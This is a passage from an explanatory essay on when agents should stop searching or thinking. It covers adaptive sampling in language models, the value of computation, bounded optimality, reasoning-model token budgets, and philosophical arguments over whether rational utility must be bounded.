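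Weitzman's rule requires knowing the distribution of scores in advance. The program instead estimates the distribution from the answers it has so far, and deliberately errs towards a high reservation value so that it doesn't stop too early. It stops when the best answer so far is worth at least the reservation value.

Kalayci and colleagues tested this on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, for 1,600 combinations. For each one they generated 960 answers and shuffled them into 100 random orders. They set the cost of each answer between 0.0002 and 0.002, and defined profit as utility minus total cost. In nearly all combinations, their method made more profit than the best fixed number of answers for that language model. In another test, they gave Best-of-N the same average number of answers. For most of the costs, their method found the higher-scoring answer more than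 54 per cent of the time, with ties counting as half a win.

Their best-known result, a 15 to 35 per cent reduction in the number of answers generated, comes from a version of the method that does not use costs. The user sets a target, such as 0.9, and the program stops at the first answer estimated to meet it. This is satisficing, since the target does not depend on the cost of an answer. The size of the saving is plausible. In the example with offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that holds out for at least 0.9 gets 0.95 on average and needs an average of 10 draws, while an agent with a fixed number of draws needs 19 to get the same average. A program that must also learn the distribution should save less than that. The language models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the answers were judged by a reward model, not by the people who might use them.

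Pandora's problem also covers choosing among language models with different costs. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) uses reservation values to decide which models are worth inspecting before sending a query to one of them.

For questions with a definite answer, a common method is to sample a language model repeatedly and return its most frequent answer. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, stop sampling once the leading answer is sufficiently likely to be the one the model gives most often. Their method uses the distribution of the model's answers to similar questions. They tested it in a simulation with eight possible answers, the most common of which had a probability of 0.5, and a required confidence of 99 per cent. Their method needed 18.07 samples on average, while an existing method without that information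 needed 44.07. Their method identified the most common answer in 99.2 per cent of 10,000 runs, and the existing method did so in practically all of them.

The savings were smaller on real questions. Huang and colleagues tested their method on three models' recorded answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. At 99 per cent confidence, it needed 6.23 samples instead of 8.04 for Qwen-2.5-72B, 5.13 instead of 7.56 for GPT-4o mini, and 9.10 instead of 12.03 for LLaMA-3.1-405B. The share of correct answers changed by less than one percentage point for each model. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also takes account of how confident the model is in each answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, it cut computation by up to 70 per cent compared with always taking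 a fixed number of samples, without losing accuracy.

An agent that stops at a set confidence level still has to decide how much confidence is worth the extra samples. Suppose a model gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent of the time, and the agent doesn't know which is more common. For 99 per cent confidence, it should stop when one answer is 12 ahead, which takes about 59 samples on average. For 99.9 per cent, it needs a lead of 18, which takes about 90. The extra 31 samples raise its chance of picking the more common answer by about 0.7 percentage points. If the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the extra samples are worth taking only if each costs less than about 0.0002. *Applications. Markov Models* treats the general problem with a loss for each kind of mistake and a fixed cost per observation. An optimal rule exists because the losses are bounded,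 while the total cost grows without limit as observations are added.

More sampling also cannot correct a model that is usually wrong. On CommonsenseQA, the most common answer was right for 87.6 per cent of questions, so an agent that always returns it can't do better by taking more samples. The correct answer was among the two most common for 93.3 per cent of questions.

Deciding when to stop also takes computing time. To calculate the exact probability that the leading answer is the most common one, Huang and colleagues would have to consider every way of matching the observed answers to the possible ones, which is about 2.4 × 10^18 ways for 20 answers. Instead, they count the two leading answers separately and group the rest together. In the simulation with eight answers, this cut the computing time from 29.8 to 14.2 milliseconds, and the number of samples needed for 99 per cent confidence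 was almost the same.

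## Deciding how long to think with limited computing power

Thinking for longer, like taking another sample, can improve a choice but uses resources. Standard expected utility theory ignores this use of resources and requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To follow the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the resources used in thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox". Lipman (1991) quotes this remark in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*.

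Herbert Simon mostly studied satisficing, but in 1976 he also described the task as finding the best decision "net of computational costs", as Russell and Subramanian (1995) recount in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. The mathematician I. J. Good had called a similar idea type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In 1968 Good and J. E. Matheson independently proposed choosing computations by how much they were expected to improve a decision. Good wanted to use this to choose which moves a chess program should examine. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the proposal into a step-by-step decision problem with an explicit model of what each computation might reveal, and used it to control a program that played Othello.

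### The value of a computation

At any moment, one of the agent's possible actions looks best. A computation may change which one that is. Its value is

(expected utility of the action that will look best afterwards) − (expected utility of the action that looks best now) − (cost of the computation)

A computation that cannot change the agent's choice is therefore not worth its cost, however much the agent learns from it.

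An example adapted from *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) shows how to apply the definition. An agent must choose between A, which is worth 1/2, and B, which is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. B's chance of success is either 1/3 or 2/3, and the agent considers both equally probable. Before choosing, the agent can simulate B as often as it likes, but each simulation lowers its utility by 0.005. Each simulation succeeds with the same probability as B.

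At the start, B is worth 1/2, the same as A. If the first simulation succeeds, the higher chance of success becomes twice as probable as the lower one, and B's expected utility rises to

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9

If the simulation fails, B's expected utility falls to 4/9 and the agent chooses A. Success and failure are equally probable, so the value of the first simulation is

(1/2 × 5/9 + 1/2 × 1/2) − 1/2 − 0.005 ≈ 0.023

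The agent should therefore run the first simulation. Suppose it succeeds. If a second simulation also succeeds, the agent will still choose B. If the second fails, the two results cancel out and B is again as good as A. Either way, B is still a best choice, so the second simulation on its own has a value of −0.005. An agent that looks only one step ahead stops after the first simulation, however little computing power each simulation used.

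It stops too early, because two failures in a row would have given it a reason to switch to A. The best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two.

| Stop when successes and failures differ by | Average number of simulations | Expected utility of the choice | Net of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no simulations) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 (looking one step ahead) | 1 | 0.528 | 0.523 |
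| 2 | 3.6 | 0.550 | 0.532 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.565 | 0.530 |

Hay and colleagues proved that looking one step ahead never makes an agent think for too long. Whenever an agent following this rule would run another computation, an agent following the best policy would too. *Learning to select computations* (2017) notes that the rule is optimal when returns diminish, as they did in the search that was best stopped after 99 steps. Returns do not diminish here, because the second simulation adds nothing by itself but can lead to a tie, where another simulation is valuable again.

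Thinking is worthwhile only up to a point, because each simulation subtracts 0.005 from the agent's payoff. Knowing B's true chance of success would raise the expected payoff from 1/2 to 7/12, so this knowledge is worth 1/12. A policy that needs more than about 17 simulations on average subtracts more than that, so it must be worse than not thinking at all. Hay and colleagues proved more generally that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the amount each computation subtracts.

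This limits the average but not any particular run. After every two simulations, the agent has a 4/9 chance of being back at a tie. In about one case in 660, it spends more than 1/12 on simulations, more than certainty would have been worth. Even then, it should continue, for the same reason that a searcher should continue after a run of bad offers.

To avoid stopping too early, the agent has to consider whole sequences of computations, which is harder. Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise that considers sequences of any length, but only sequences about a single action. In tests with 25 possible actions, this policy lost less utility than all its rivals, counting the utility deducted for each simulation. As that deduction shrank, the one-step policy soon stopped improving, because it quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

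They also modified a program that plays the board game Go. The new version stopped simulating games when the estimated benefit of continuing was too small, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, it won up to 64 per cent of its games against the original version.

### The regress

Choosing a good stopping policy also takes computation. Hay and colleagues found that for a choice between one action of known value and one uncertain action, the time needed to calculate the best policy grows with the square of 1/c, where c is the utility deducted for each simulation. Halving c makes this calculation take about four times as long. The agent might first consider whether the calculation is worthwhile, but that takes computation too.

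Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the regress with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. She could first decide how to make that decision, for example with a rule of thumb or a detailed forecast. Before that, she could decide how to choose between these methods, and so on. It seems inconsistent to stop at any level and assume that she chooses perfectly there, because if she is too limited to simply pick the best amount, it is unclear why she could simply pick the best method.

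Lipman tried to show that the regress is harmless. In his example, an agent can take $100 for certain or a prize that is $200 if a 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. The agent has all the information it needs but doesn't know the answer. It could test the number, look for a quicker test, or buy a book of algorithms. Lipman added all such procedures to the agent's list of options. The agent may be unsure how well each procedure works, so he also added procedures for reducing that uncertainty, and so on. The regress ends if some list already contains every procedure for reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options on it.

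Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on usually leave out some procedures, even when all the finite levels are combined. For example, a procedure could use one computation from the first level, then one from the second, then one from the third, for as long as it runs, and so belong to no finite level. Lipman therefore added further levels after all the finite ones, and proved that the list eventually stops growing. (The proof assumes a limit, possibly an infinite one, on how much a single computation can reveal.) The theorist works through these levels to describe the agent's options, and then assumes that the agent picks the one that looks best to it. The agent doesn't have to work through the levels itself.

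Lipman acknowledged that his proof gives no method for constructing the list. The proof also takes the agent's first impressions of its options as given, however mistaken they are, and no procedure can settle the agent's uncertainty about that same procedure. Even a complete list may have no best option. If an agent may name any number below 1, larger numbers are better, and naming one takes no effort, then every answer on the complete list is worse than some other answer on it.

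Thorstad objected that such long hierarchies have little to do with the problems limited agents face, since each level takes more effort to think through and further levels soon add little. He also rejected Jon Elster's proposal to end the regress by satisficing at some level, because a satisficer needs a standard and an order for looking at the options, and it could deliberate about both.

Thorstad preferred to judge each level separately. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. They may be right not to check every quick answer, but their answer is still wrong. Judging the levels separately helps with the regress because an agent can choose well at one level without first choosing well at every level above it.

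### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian changed the question. Instead of asking which action or which series of computations is best, they asked which program is best for a given machine. They called such a program bounded-optimal, where "bounded" refers to the machine's resources and not to utility. In symbols, the best program is the l that maximises

V(l, M, E)

where M is the machine, E is its environment, and V is the expected utility of running l on M in E. The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so slow thinking counts against it. A chess program that finds the perfect move after its time has run out loses the game.

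Russell and Subramanian considered a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which is 2^26 bits, or about 67 million. Each bit is either 0 or 1, so the memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because this number is finite, at least one program must have the highest expected score in tournament play.

They also gave a much smaller example. A machine has three procedures for choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and find actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline will arrive at a random moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine will then take the best action it has found. If it runs only the 7-second procedure, it has a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time, which is worth 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth

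0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

No other sequence is worth more. The designer works this out in advance, and the machine never has to consider how long to think.

This ends the regress for the machine. A program may include steps for deciding how long to think, and further steps for deciding how long to spend on that decision, but they all share the same memory and time. If these steps aren't worth the memory and time they use, some program without them is better. The designer still has to find the best program, and that search also uses resources.

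A best program can exist even when there is no best action. In the game of naming a number below 1, the programs that fit on a machine can give only finitely many answers, so one of them is the highest. The same is true if the agent may name any whole number and gets that much utility. A cap on utility matters only if programs can use random numbers. Without a cap, such a program could have infinite expected utility, as the method of adding a 0 for every head does.

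Russell and Subramanian said they could not yet identify the best chess program for their 8-megabyte computer. They built provably best programs only for very simple agents, such as a simulated mail sorter that runs a fixed series of procedures.

They also considered a weaker goal, in which a program need only match the best one when given a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. One such program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, until the deadline arrives. It may have to finish a procedure designed for almost twice the available time, and running the earlier procedures first can double the total again. On a machine four times as fast, it therefore does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline.

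### Armstrong's finite policies

Armstrong gave a similar answer to his own puzzles in *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*. He considered a deal like the one God offers Donald, in which accepting every offer leads to an eternity in Hell. A physical agent with an hour to think can consider only finitely many next steps, such as choosing the number of days it will accept, working out a rule, or putting off the decision for another hour. It can estimate the expected utility of each step, allowing for how well it keeps its resolutions, and take the one with the highest estimate. In effect, it chooses among the finitely many policies it could carry out.

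Armstrong noted that if the thinking period is so short that the agent reconsiders every second, thinking a little more will nearly always look best. His method can therefore bring back the risk that the agent never stops thinking.

The best policy in Armstrong's problem is to stay in Hell as long as possible without staying forever, so he linked the most an agent can gain to its Busy Beaver number, the largest number of steps a program of a given size can run before halting. For Turing machines, simple model computers with an unlimited tape for notes, the size is the number of internal states. A machine with two states can run for at most 6 steps before halting, one with three for 21, one with four for 107, and one with five for 47,176,870.

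No program can compute all the Busy Beaver numbers. If one could, it could also tell whether any given program ever halts, by running it for the Busy Beaver number of steps for its length and checking whether it had stopped. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. A best policy exists, but an agent therefore cannot in general work it out, and searching for it brings back the regress. Armstrong conceded that the agent probably would not find "anything close to it", and that its success depends on its policy for finding policies, and on its policy for finding those.

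If the agent's memory is fixed and it cannot write notes elsewhere, its best policy is computable in principle. An agent with 10 bits of memory has only 1,024 internal states. If it uses no random numbers and every offer looks the same, it can accept at most 1,023 deals before refusing one, because if it accepted more, it would repeat a state and keep accepting forever. It can continue much longer if it flips a coin every day and refuses after 1,000 heads in a row. It then only has to remember the length of the current run, and on average it will accept deals for about 10^301 days before refusing. For a computer with millions of bits of memory, finding the best policy by trying every program would take far more computing power than the computer has.

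This search matters much less if utility is capped. If accepting n deals is worth n/(n + 1), an agent that counts to 1,023 gets more than 0.999, so a cleverer policy can add less than 0.001. Never stopping is worth 0 or less, so even a 0.1 per cent chance of it would outweigh that gain. Without a cap, enough extra days could justify the risk.

This solution doesn't work for an agent with unlimited computation. Armstrong accepted that God, or any being that could complete infinitely many computations, would have infinitely many policies and no best one. One commenter thought that appealing to limits on storage or computing power only avoids the real problem, which has no solution, just as there is no largest integer. This is a good objection if the aim is to describe what an ideally rational agent would do. It matters less for a physical agent, which needs only a good policy that it can carry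 out.

### How long reasoning models think

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer, so their thinking can be measured in tokens (words or parts of words). *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as reasoning past the point where it is useful, and underthinking as stopping while more reasoning would still be useful. Recent tests have found both overthinking and underthinking.

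*When2Think* (2026) presents a method for teaching models when and how much to reason, and compares it with a model called R1-Distill. On the easiest level of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems with five levels of difficulty, R1-Distill wrote 1,199 tokens per problem on average. On the hardest level, the new method used 2,276 fewer tokens than R1-Distill without losing accuracy. R1-Distill therefore thought for longer about harder problems, but much of that thinking was unnecessary. On GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems altered to make them trickier, the method instead increased reasoning by 462 tokens and improved accuracy by 6.3 percentage points.

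A model with limited computing power should think where it gains the most, which may not be on the hardest problems. Suppose it has 3,000 tokens for an exam in which every question is worth one point. Ten questions need 200 tokens each, and one needs 3,000. The model should answer the ten easy questions and skip the hard one. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) similarly distinguishes recognizing that a problem is difficult from deciding how much thought to give it.

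*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) tested five open-weight models and two DeepSeek-V4 models on this kind of choice. Each model had to answer several questions from one shared token budget. As it worked, it had to estimate how many tokens each question would need and how likely it was to answer correctly, and abandon questions that were no longer worth the effort. The experimenters varied the value, difficulty and order of the questions, and also tried telling the models to plan first. They concluded that reasoning models fail to ration their computation across questions.

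Wasted computation is also a practical problem for AI agents that work on their own for long periods. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists runaway resource use among their recurring failures. He attributes it partly to operating systems running programs without checking whether continuing is worthwhile. Limits on time and memory come from outside the program. They guarantee that an agent stops, but they can cut off useful thinking or allow a lot of useless thinking first.

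## Arguments that rational utility must be bounded

Some economists and philosophers have argued that a rational agent must have bounded utility, however much computing power it has. The oldest argument for this starts with the St Petersburg game. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays the player $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected payout is

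1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, although the player has a 3/4 chance of winning no more than $4. Nicolaus Bernoulli posed an early version in 1713. The game takes its name from the St Petersburg journal in which his cousin Daniel discussed it in 1738.

Daniel Bernoulli's solution resembled Gabriel Cramer's, but he proposed that the utility of money grows with its logarithm rather than its square root. To a player with no other money, a ticket is then worth the same as a sure $4, compared with about $5.80 under Cramer's proposal.

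Neither solution works if the casino can change the prizes. The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the casino can raise them enough to make up for the player's diminishing returns. If utility is unbounded above, for every n there is some prize with a utility of at least 2^n. The casino can offer that prize for a first head on toss n, which has a probability of 1/2^n. Each possible result then adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The table gives prizes worth exactly 2^n to three agents.

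| First head on toss | Probability | Prize if utility is x | Prize if utility is √x | Prize if utility is log₂ x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $4 | $4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $16 | $16 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $64 | $256 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | $256 | $65,536 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $32 | $1,024 | $4,294,967,296 |

The casino cannot do this to an agent with bounded utility, because no prize is worth more than the bound.

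The argument from the game to a bound on utility assumes that any gamble over possible outcomes could be an option, that rational agents rank options by expected utility, and that no rational agent would pay every finite price for a ticket. Critics have rejected each of these premises, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Richard Jeffrey thought that anyone who offers the game is lying, since no bank has unlimited funds. But if an agent thinks there is even a tiny chance that the offer is genuine, its expected utility is still infinite, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinite.

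In 1777 the Comte de Buffon proposed ignoring any probability of 1/10,000 or less, on the grounds that a healthy man of 56 ignores a similar chance of dying within a day. Only the first 13 tosses then count, and a ticket is worth $13. But every possible order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, and one of them must occur. Alan Hájek and Harris Nover accepted that a ticket is worth any finite price. If the casino stops the game after n tosses, a ticket is worth $n, and the full game is better than every shortened game. Their position is strange but not contradictory, so the argument for bounded utility needs more than the strangeness of the price.

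### Savage's axioms and the acts they cover

A bound might instead follow from the axioms of expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because one of them requires preferences to be continuous. This means that if an agent prefers C to B and B to A, some lottery between A and C must be exactly as good as B. If C had infinite utility, even the smallest chance of it would be better than B, so no lottery between A and C would be exactly as good as B.

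This rules out a single outcome of infinite value, but not an endless series of outcomes with ever larger finite values. For example, an agent whose utility is the number of paper clips satisfies the axiom. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, and the St Petersburg game has infinitely many. A bound follows if the agent must also rank every infinite lottery by its expected utility, but the axioms do not require this. An agent could give every outcome a utility of 0 and some infinite lottery over those outcomes a utility of 1, and still satisfy all the axioms.

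Leonard Savage's axioms of 1954 imply that utility is bounded. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts, which assign a consequence to every possible state of the world. He and Peter Fishburn discovered only later that the axioms limit utility, and Fishburn published the result in 1970.

Three of Savage's assumptions produce the bound:

- Every way of assigning consequences to states is an act, and the agent can compare any two acts.
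- If one act is better than another, the agent can divide the states into events so improbable that changing either act's consequence on any one of them would not reverse the preference. (This is Savage's postulate P6.)
- If an act is at least as good as every consequence another act might have, it is at least as good as that other act. (This is part of P7.)

Suppose that utility has no upper bound. P6 allows the agent to divide the states into separate events with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Let f be an act whose consequences on these events have utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. Then f is better than any single consequence, because even a version of f that yields these consequences on only the first N events has an expected utility of at least N, for any N. Let g be the same as f except for a better consequence on the first event, so that g is better than f. But f is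 better than every consequence g might have, so by P7 f is at least as good as g, which contradicts g being better than f.

Many theorists blamed P6 and P7 for the contradiction, because P6 supplies the events and P7 the last step. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, instead blamed the assumption that the agent can compare all acts. There is no contradiction if the agent does not have to rank f and g. Wakker knew of no sensible way to rank all the acts whose expected utility is infinite or undefined, and credited Menger with seeing the underlying problem.

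In Wakker's version, the agent must rank all acts with finitely many consequences, which he called step acts, but it need not rank every other act. The acts it does rank must meet two conditions. First, each must be exactly as good as some step act, which excludes f because f is better than all of them. The second condition, truncation-continuity, requires that an act better than some step act remain better when all its consequences above some sufficiently high level are lowered to that level. A matching condition covers very bad consequences, so remote possibilities cannot contribute much.

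With these changes, Wakker proved that the agent maximises expected utility, that all its expected utilities are finite, and that its utility function may be unbounded. For example, the agent can rank a game that pays 1.5^n units of utility if a coin first lands heads on toss n. The prizes have no upper limit, but the expected utility is 3/4 + 9/16 + 27/64 + …, which equals 3. For lotteries with given probabilities, Fishburn had already found axioms that keep expected utilities finite without requiring utility to be bounded, in *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975).

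The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* defends such changes by comparing expected utility with the area under a curve. Some curves, such as an endless sine wave, have no well-defined total area, and mathematicians accept this without concluding that numbers must have an upper limit. One reader objected that the proposal was like getting round Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting by excluding the elections that cause trouble. Some people do give the St Petersburg game a positive probability and can say whether they would pay to play. The post's author replied that such people may have preferences about these games, but those preferences cannot satisfy Savage's axioms either.

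Savage's theorem does not show that unbounded utility is irrational, since an agent may not need to rank every conceivable act. But if someone offers the agent a choice between f and g, Wakker's axioms don't help it choose.

### McGee's bets

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee gave a different kind of argument, in which an agent with unbounded utility accepts a series of favourable bets and is certain to lose. In Arntzenius and colleagues' version, Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. He offers Bill, who values every dollar equally, an infinite series of bets. After the first bet, each possible loss is twice the previous one plus $2, and each possible gain is twice the previous one plus $3.

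| | Never tails (probability 0) | Tails on toss 1 (1/2) | Toss 2 (1/4) | Toss 3 (1/8) | Toss 4 (1/16) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −1 | +3 | | | | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | | −4 | +9 | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | | −10 | +21 | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |
| Bet 5 | | | | | −46 | 0.03125 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

(Bet 5 also pays $93 for tails on toss 5, which is outside the table.)

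Every bet has a positive expected gain, so Bill takes them all. But whenever the first tail comes, he wins one dollar less on one bet than he loses on the next, so Ivan can collect a dollar from him without tossing the coin.

Bill would have done better to stop at some point. The first ten bets together have an expected gain of about $1.999. He has one chance in 1,024 of winning $3,069, an equal chance of breaking even, and otherwise loses $1. Each additional bet halves the chance of the big win and slightly more than doubles its size, but if he takes all the bets, no outcome leaves him ahead.

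Ivan's scheme would fail if utility were bounded. To make each bet favourable and still guarantee an overall loss, he has to at least double the stakes each time, measured in utility. Eventually, the next prize would have to be worth more than the bound.

One objection is that no one could really accept infinitely many bets. McGee's answer, which *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes, was that it would be surprising if rationality depended on having only finitely many choices to make. Arntzenius and colleagues had a deeper objection. A sure loss seems to reveal irrationality because someone who finds each bet in a package favourable seems committed to finding the whole package favourable. This principle fails for infinite packages, such as the slices of Satan's apple. Eve's utility in that example is bounded, so bounding utility does not prevent the failure.

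They supported this with a version of Ivan's bets in which no one risks more than $1. Ivan splits each bet into one small bet for each dollar at risk, and offers each small bet to a different person. Each person risks $1 to win more than $2, and is half as likely to win as to lose. The people as a group still lose a dollar for certain. Arntzenius and colleagues noted that the small bets can attract people with bounded utility. Their utility must be nearly linear over small sums, because the later bets offer only slightly more than $2. Utility that rises linearly up to a million dollars and then stays flat would meet this condition. A simpler example involves no chance. If friends stand in an infinite line, and friend n hands $n to friend n − 1, everyone ends up $1 richer.

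These examples make it hard to treat McGee's sure loss as proof that Bill's utilities are at fault. Arntzenius and colleagues also gave a positive reason to allow unbounded utility. They imagined that Methuselah sincerely reports that for every probability p above 0, there is some number of years n such that he prefers a chance p of living n more years to a sure dollar. His preferences seem coherent. But if U(n) is the utility of n extra years and U($1) is that of a dollar, he prefers the gamble only if

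p × U(n) > U($1)

and therefore U(n) > U($1)/p. As p shrinks, the right-hand side grows without limit, so Methuselah's utility is unbounded.

### The Countable Sure-Thing Principle

Unbounded utility can also get an agent into trouble after only two choices. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, described Lin, who values money linearly and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. Someone in Long Beach offers Lin $100 plus a ticket for an identical game with a different coin, in exchange for Lin's ticket. The journey costs $50, so Lin expects to gain $50 and sets off.

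On the doorstep she learns that the other ticket has paid out $16. Swapping would give her $116, but her own ticket, whose result she doesn't know, is worth more to her than any finite sum. So she keeps it and goes home with the ticket she started with and $50 less. This would have happened whatever the other ticket had paid, because its payout was certain to be finite.

Lin could foresee this and stay at home. But in another version, the other person will visit her, tell her what her ticket has paid, and offer to swap if she adds $100. Lin knows that she would accept, because she would prefer an unknown ticket to any finite payout. Before the visit, though, she thinks $100 is too much to pay to swap her ticket for one just like it. So she pays $50 to avoid the visit, even though she could have let the person come, refused the swap and kept her ticket for free.

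Russell and Isaacs traced the trouble to a principle that Lin violates, the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. It applies to any division of what might happen into separate cases, each with a positive probability. There may be infinitely many cases, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If option B is at least as good as option A in every case, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better in some case, it is better overall. Savage's ordinary sure-thing principle is equivalent to the same rule for finitely many cases.

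If the cases are the possible payouts of Lin's ticket, the other ticket is better in every case. The reverse is true if the cases are the other ticket's possible payouts. By the principle, each ticket would have to be better than the other, so no one with Lin's preferences can satisfy it.

The replies to McGee are less effective here. Arntzenius and colleagues could excuse someone who picks an inferior plan when every plan is inferior to another, but Lin could have stayed at home, which no other plan was sure to beat. They could also say that she is rational but cannot bind her later self. Russell and Isaacs pointed out that this would also excuse people who violate the sure-thing principle when there are only finitely many cases. Such people also choose plans that are sure to turn out worse than an alternative, and pay to avoid information. Anyone who accepts these as objections in finite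 cases needs a special reason to dismiss them in Lin's case.

Russell and Isaacs proved that the principle rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last. Such comparisons need a baseline, such as staying at home. A trip to the aquarium is at least twice as good as a trip to the park if an even chance of the aquarium or home is at least as good as the park for certain. If ordinary numbers can represent an agent's preferences, ruling out these series means that its utility is bounded. But the principle also permits some preferences that no ordinary utility function can represent. Maggie, for example, always prefers the option with the higher chance of going to the aquarium and considers the chance of the park only to break ties, so the aquarium is infinitely better to her than the park. The principle permits her preferences because she likes nothing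 better than the aquarium, so they contain no endless series.

Robert Aumann's more intuitive argument for a bound has the same limitation. If utility were unbounded, then however slim the chance of winning, some prize would be good enough that an agent would give up a long and happy life for that chance. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* calls this argument very convincing against unbounded utility but ineffective against infinite utility, since a long and happy life might have infinite utility, with nothing preferable to it. Russell and Isaacs put less weight on such intuitions. In one experiment, people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as others did to save 20,000, which suggests that feelings about very large numbers are unreliable. Russell and Isaacs were also unsure of their own conclusion, because Methuselah's preferences seemed fine to them.

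### A gamble that is better than itself

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar result without assuming that the agent has a utility function, or even that it can compare all its options. His proof, in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, starts from a baseline outcome and an endless series of prizes. An even chance of the baseline or the first prize is better than a guaranteed baseline, an even chance of the baseline or the second prize is better than a guaranteed first prize, and so on up the series.

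Let L be a lottery that gives the baseline with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on. We can improve every possible result by replacing the baseline with an even chance of the baseline or the first prize, the first prize with an even chance of the baseline or the second prize, and so on. Each result has now been replaced by a gamble with a 1/2 chance of the baseline, so the baseline's total probability is 1/2. The first prize has half of the baseline's original 1/2, or 1/4, the second has half of the first prize's original 1/4, or 1/8, and so on. These are the same probabilities as in L, so if improving every possible result of a lottery improves the lottery, L is better than itself.

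A defender of unbounded utility could argue that gambles like L are exempt from this rule because they are better than everything they might yield. This argument is harder to make when both gains and losses are unlimited. Suppose a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player values money linearly. The player loses $2 if the first heads comes on toss 1, wins $8 if it comes on toss 2, loses $24 on toss 3, wins $64 on toss 4, and so on, with n × 2^n dollars at stake on toss n.

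If the player learns only that the first head came on toss 1 or 2, the expected gain is

2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 8 = 4/3

If the head came on toss 3 or 4, the expected gain is $5.33, and it is higher for each later pair. The game therefore seems better than a sure $1. But the player could pair the tosses differently. If the head came on toss 1, the player loses $2. If it came on toss 2 or 3, the expected loss is $2.67, and it is larger for each later pair. The game therefore seems no better than a sure loss of $2. To avoid this contradiction, the player has to deny that if every gamble in a mixture is at least as good as some outcome, the mixture is too. Christiano found this principle so hard to give up that he suggested someone committed to unbounded utility might do better to stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty.

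A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* drew a milder lesson from the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which also seems to be positive or negative depending on how its terms are grouped. Mathematicians accept that some sums have no defined value, rather than infer that there is a largest whole number. An agent could likewise accept that some gambles have no defined value, as Wakker's agent may, but it would then be unable to decide whether to take such a gamble if someone offered it.

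### Short descriptions of enormous prizes

De Blanc's results suggest that an agent with a broad enough range of hypotheses meets such a gamble in every decision. In algorithmic probability, an approach that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, each hypothesis is a computer program, and each extra bit of length roughly halves its probability. But a slightly longer program can describe a far larger world. The largest quantity that a program of a given length can describe grows faster than any computable function, as the Busy Beaver numbers do.

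De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) uses this to construct a series of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. It proves that, under an algorithmic probability distribution, a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. His 2009 result about an agent's policies has a similar basis.

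De Blanc listed several alternatives to bounding utility. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, care about something other than what it perceives, or have a utility function that no program can compute. For example, suppose the utility of a series of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility has no upper limit, but high values require long programs, which are improbable, so expected utility stays finite. It is hard to see why anyone would want such a utility function, though, and de Blanc suggested that a bound may be the simplest remedy.

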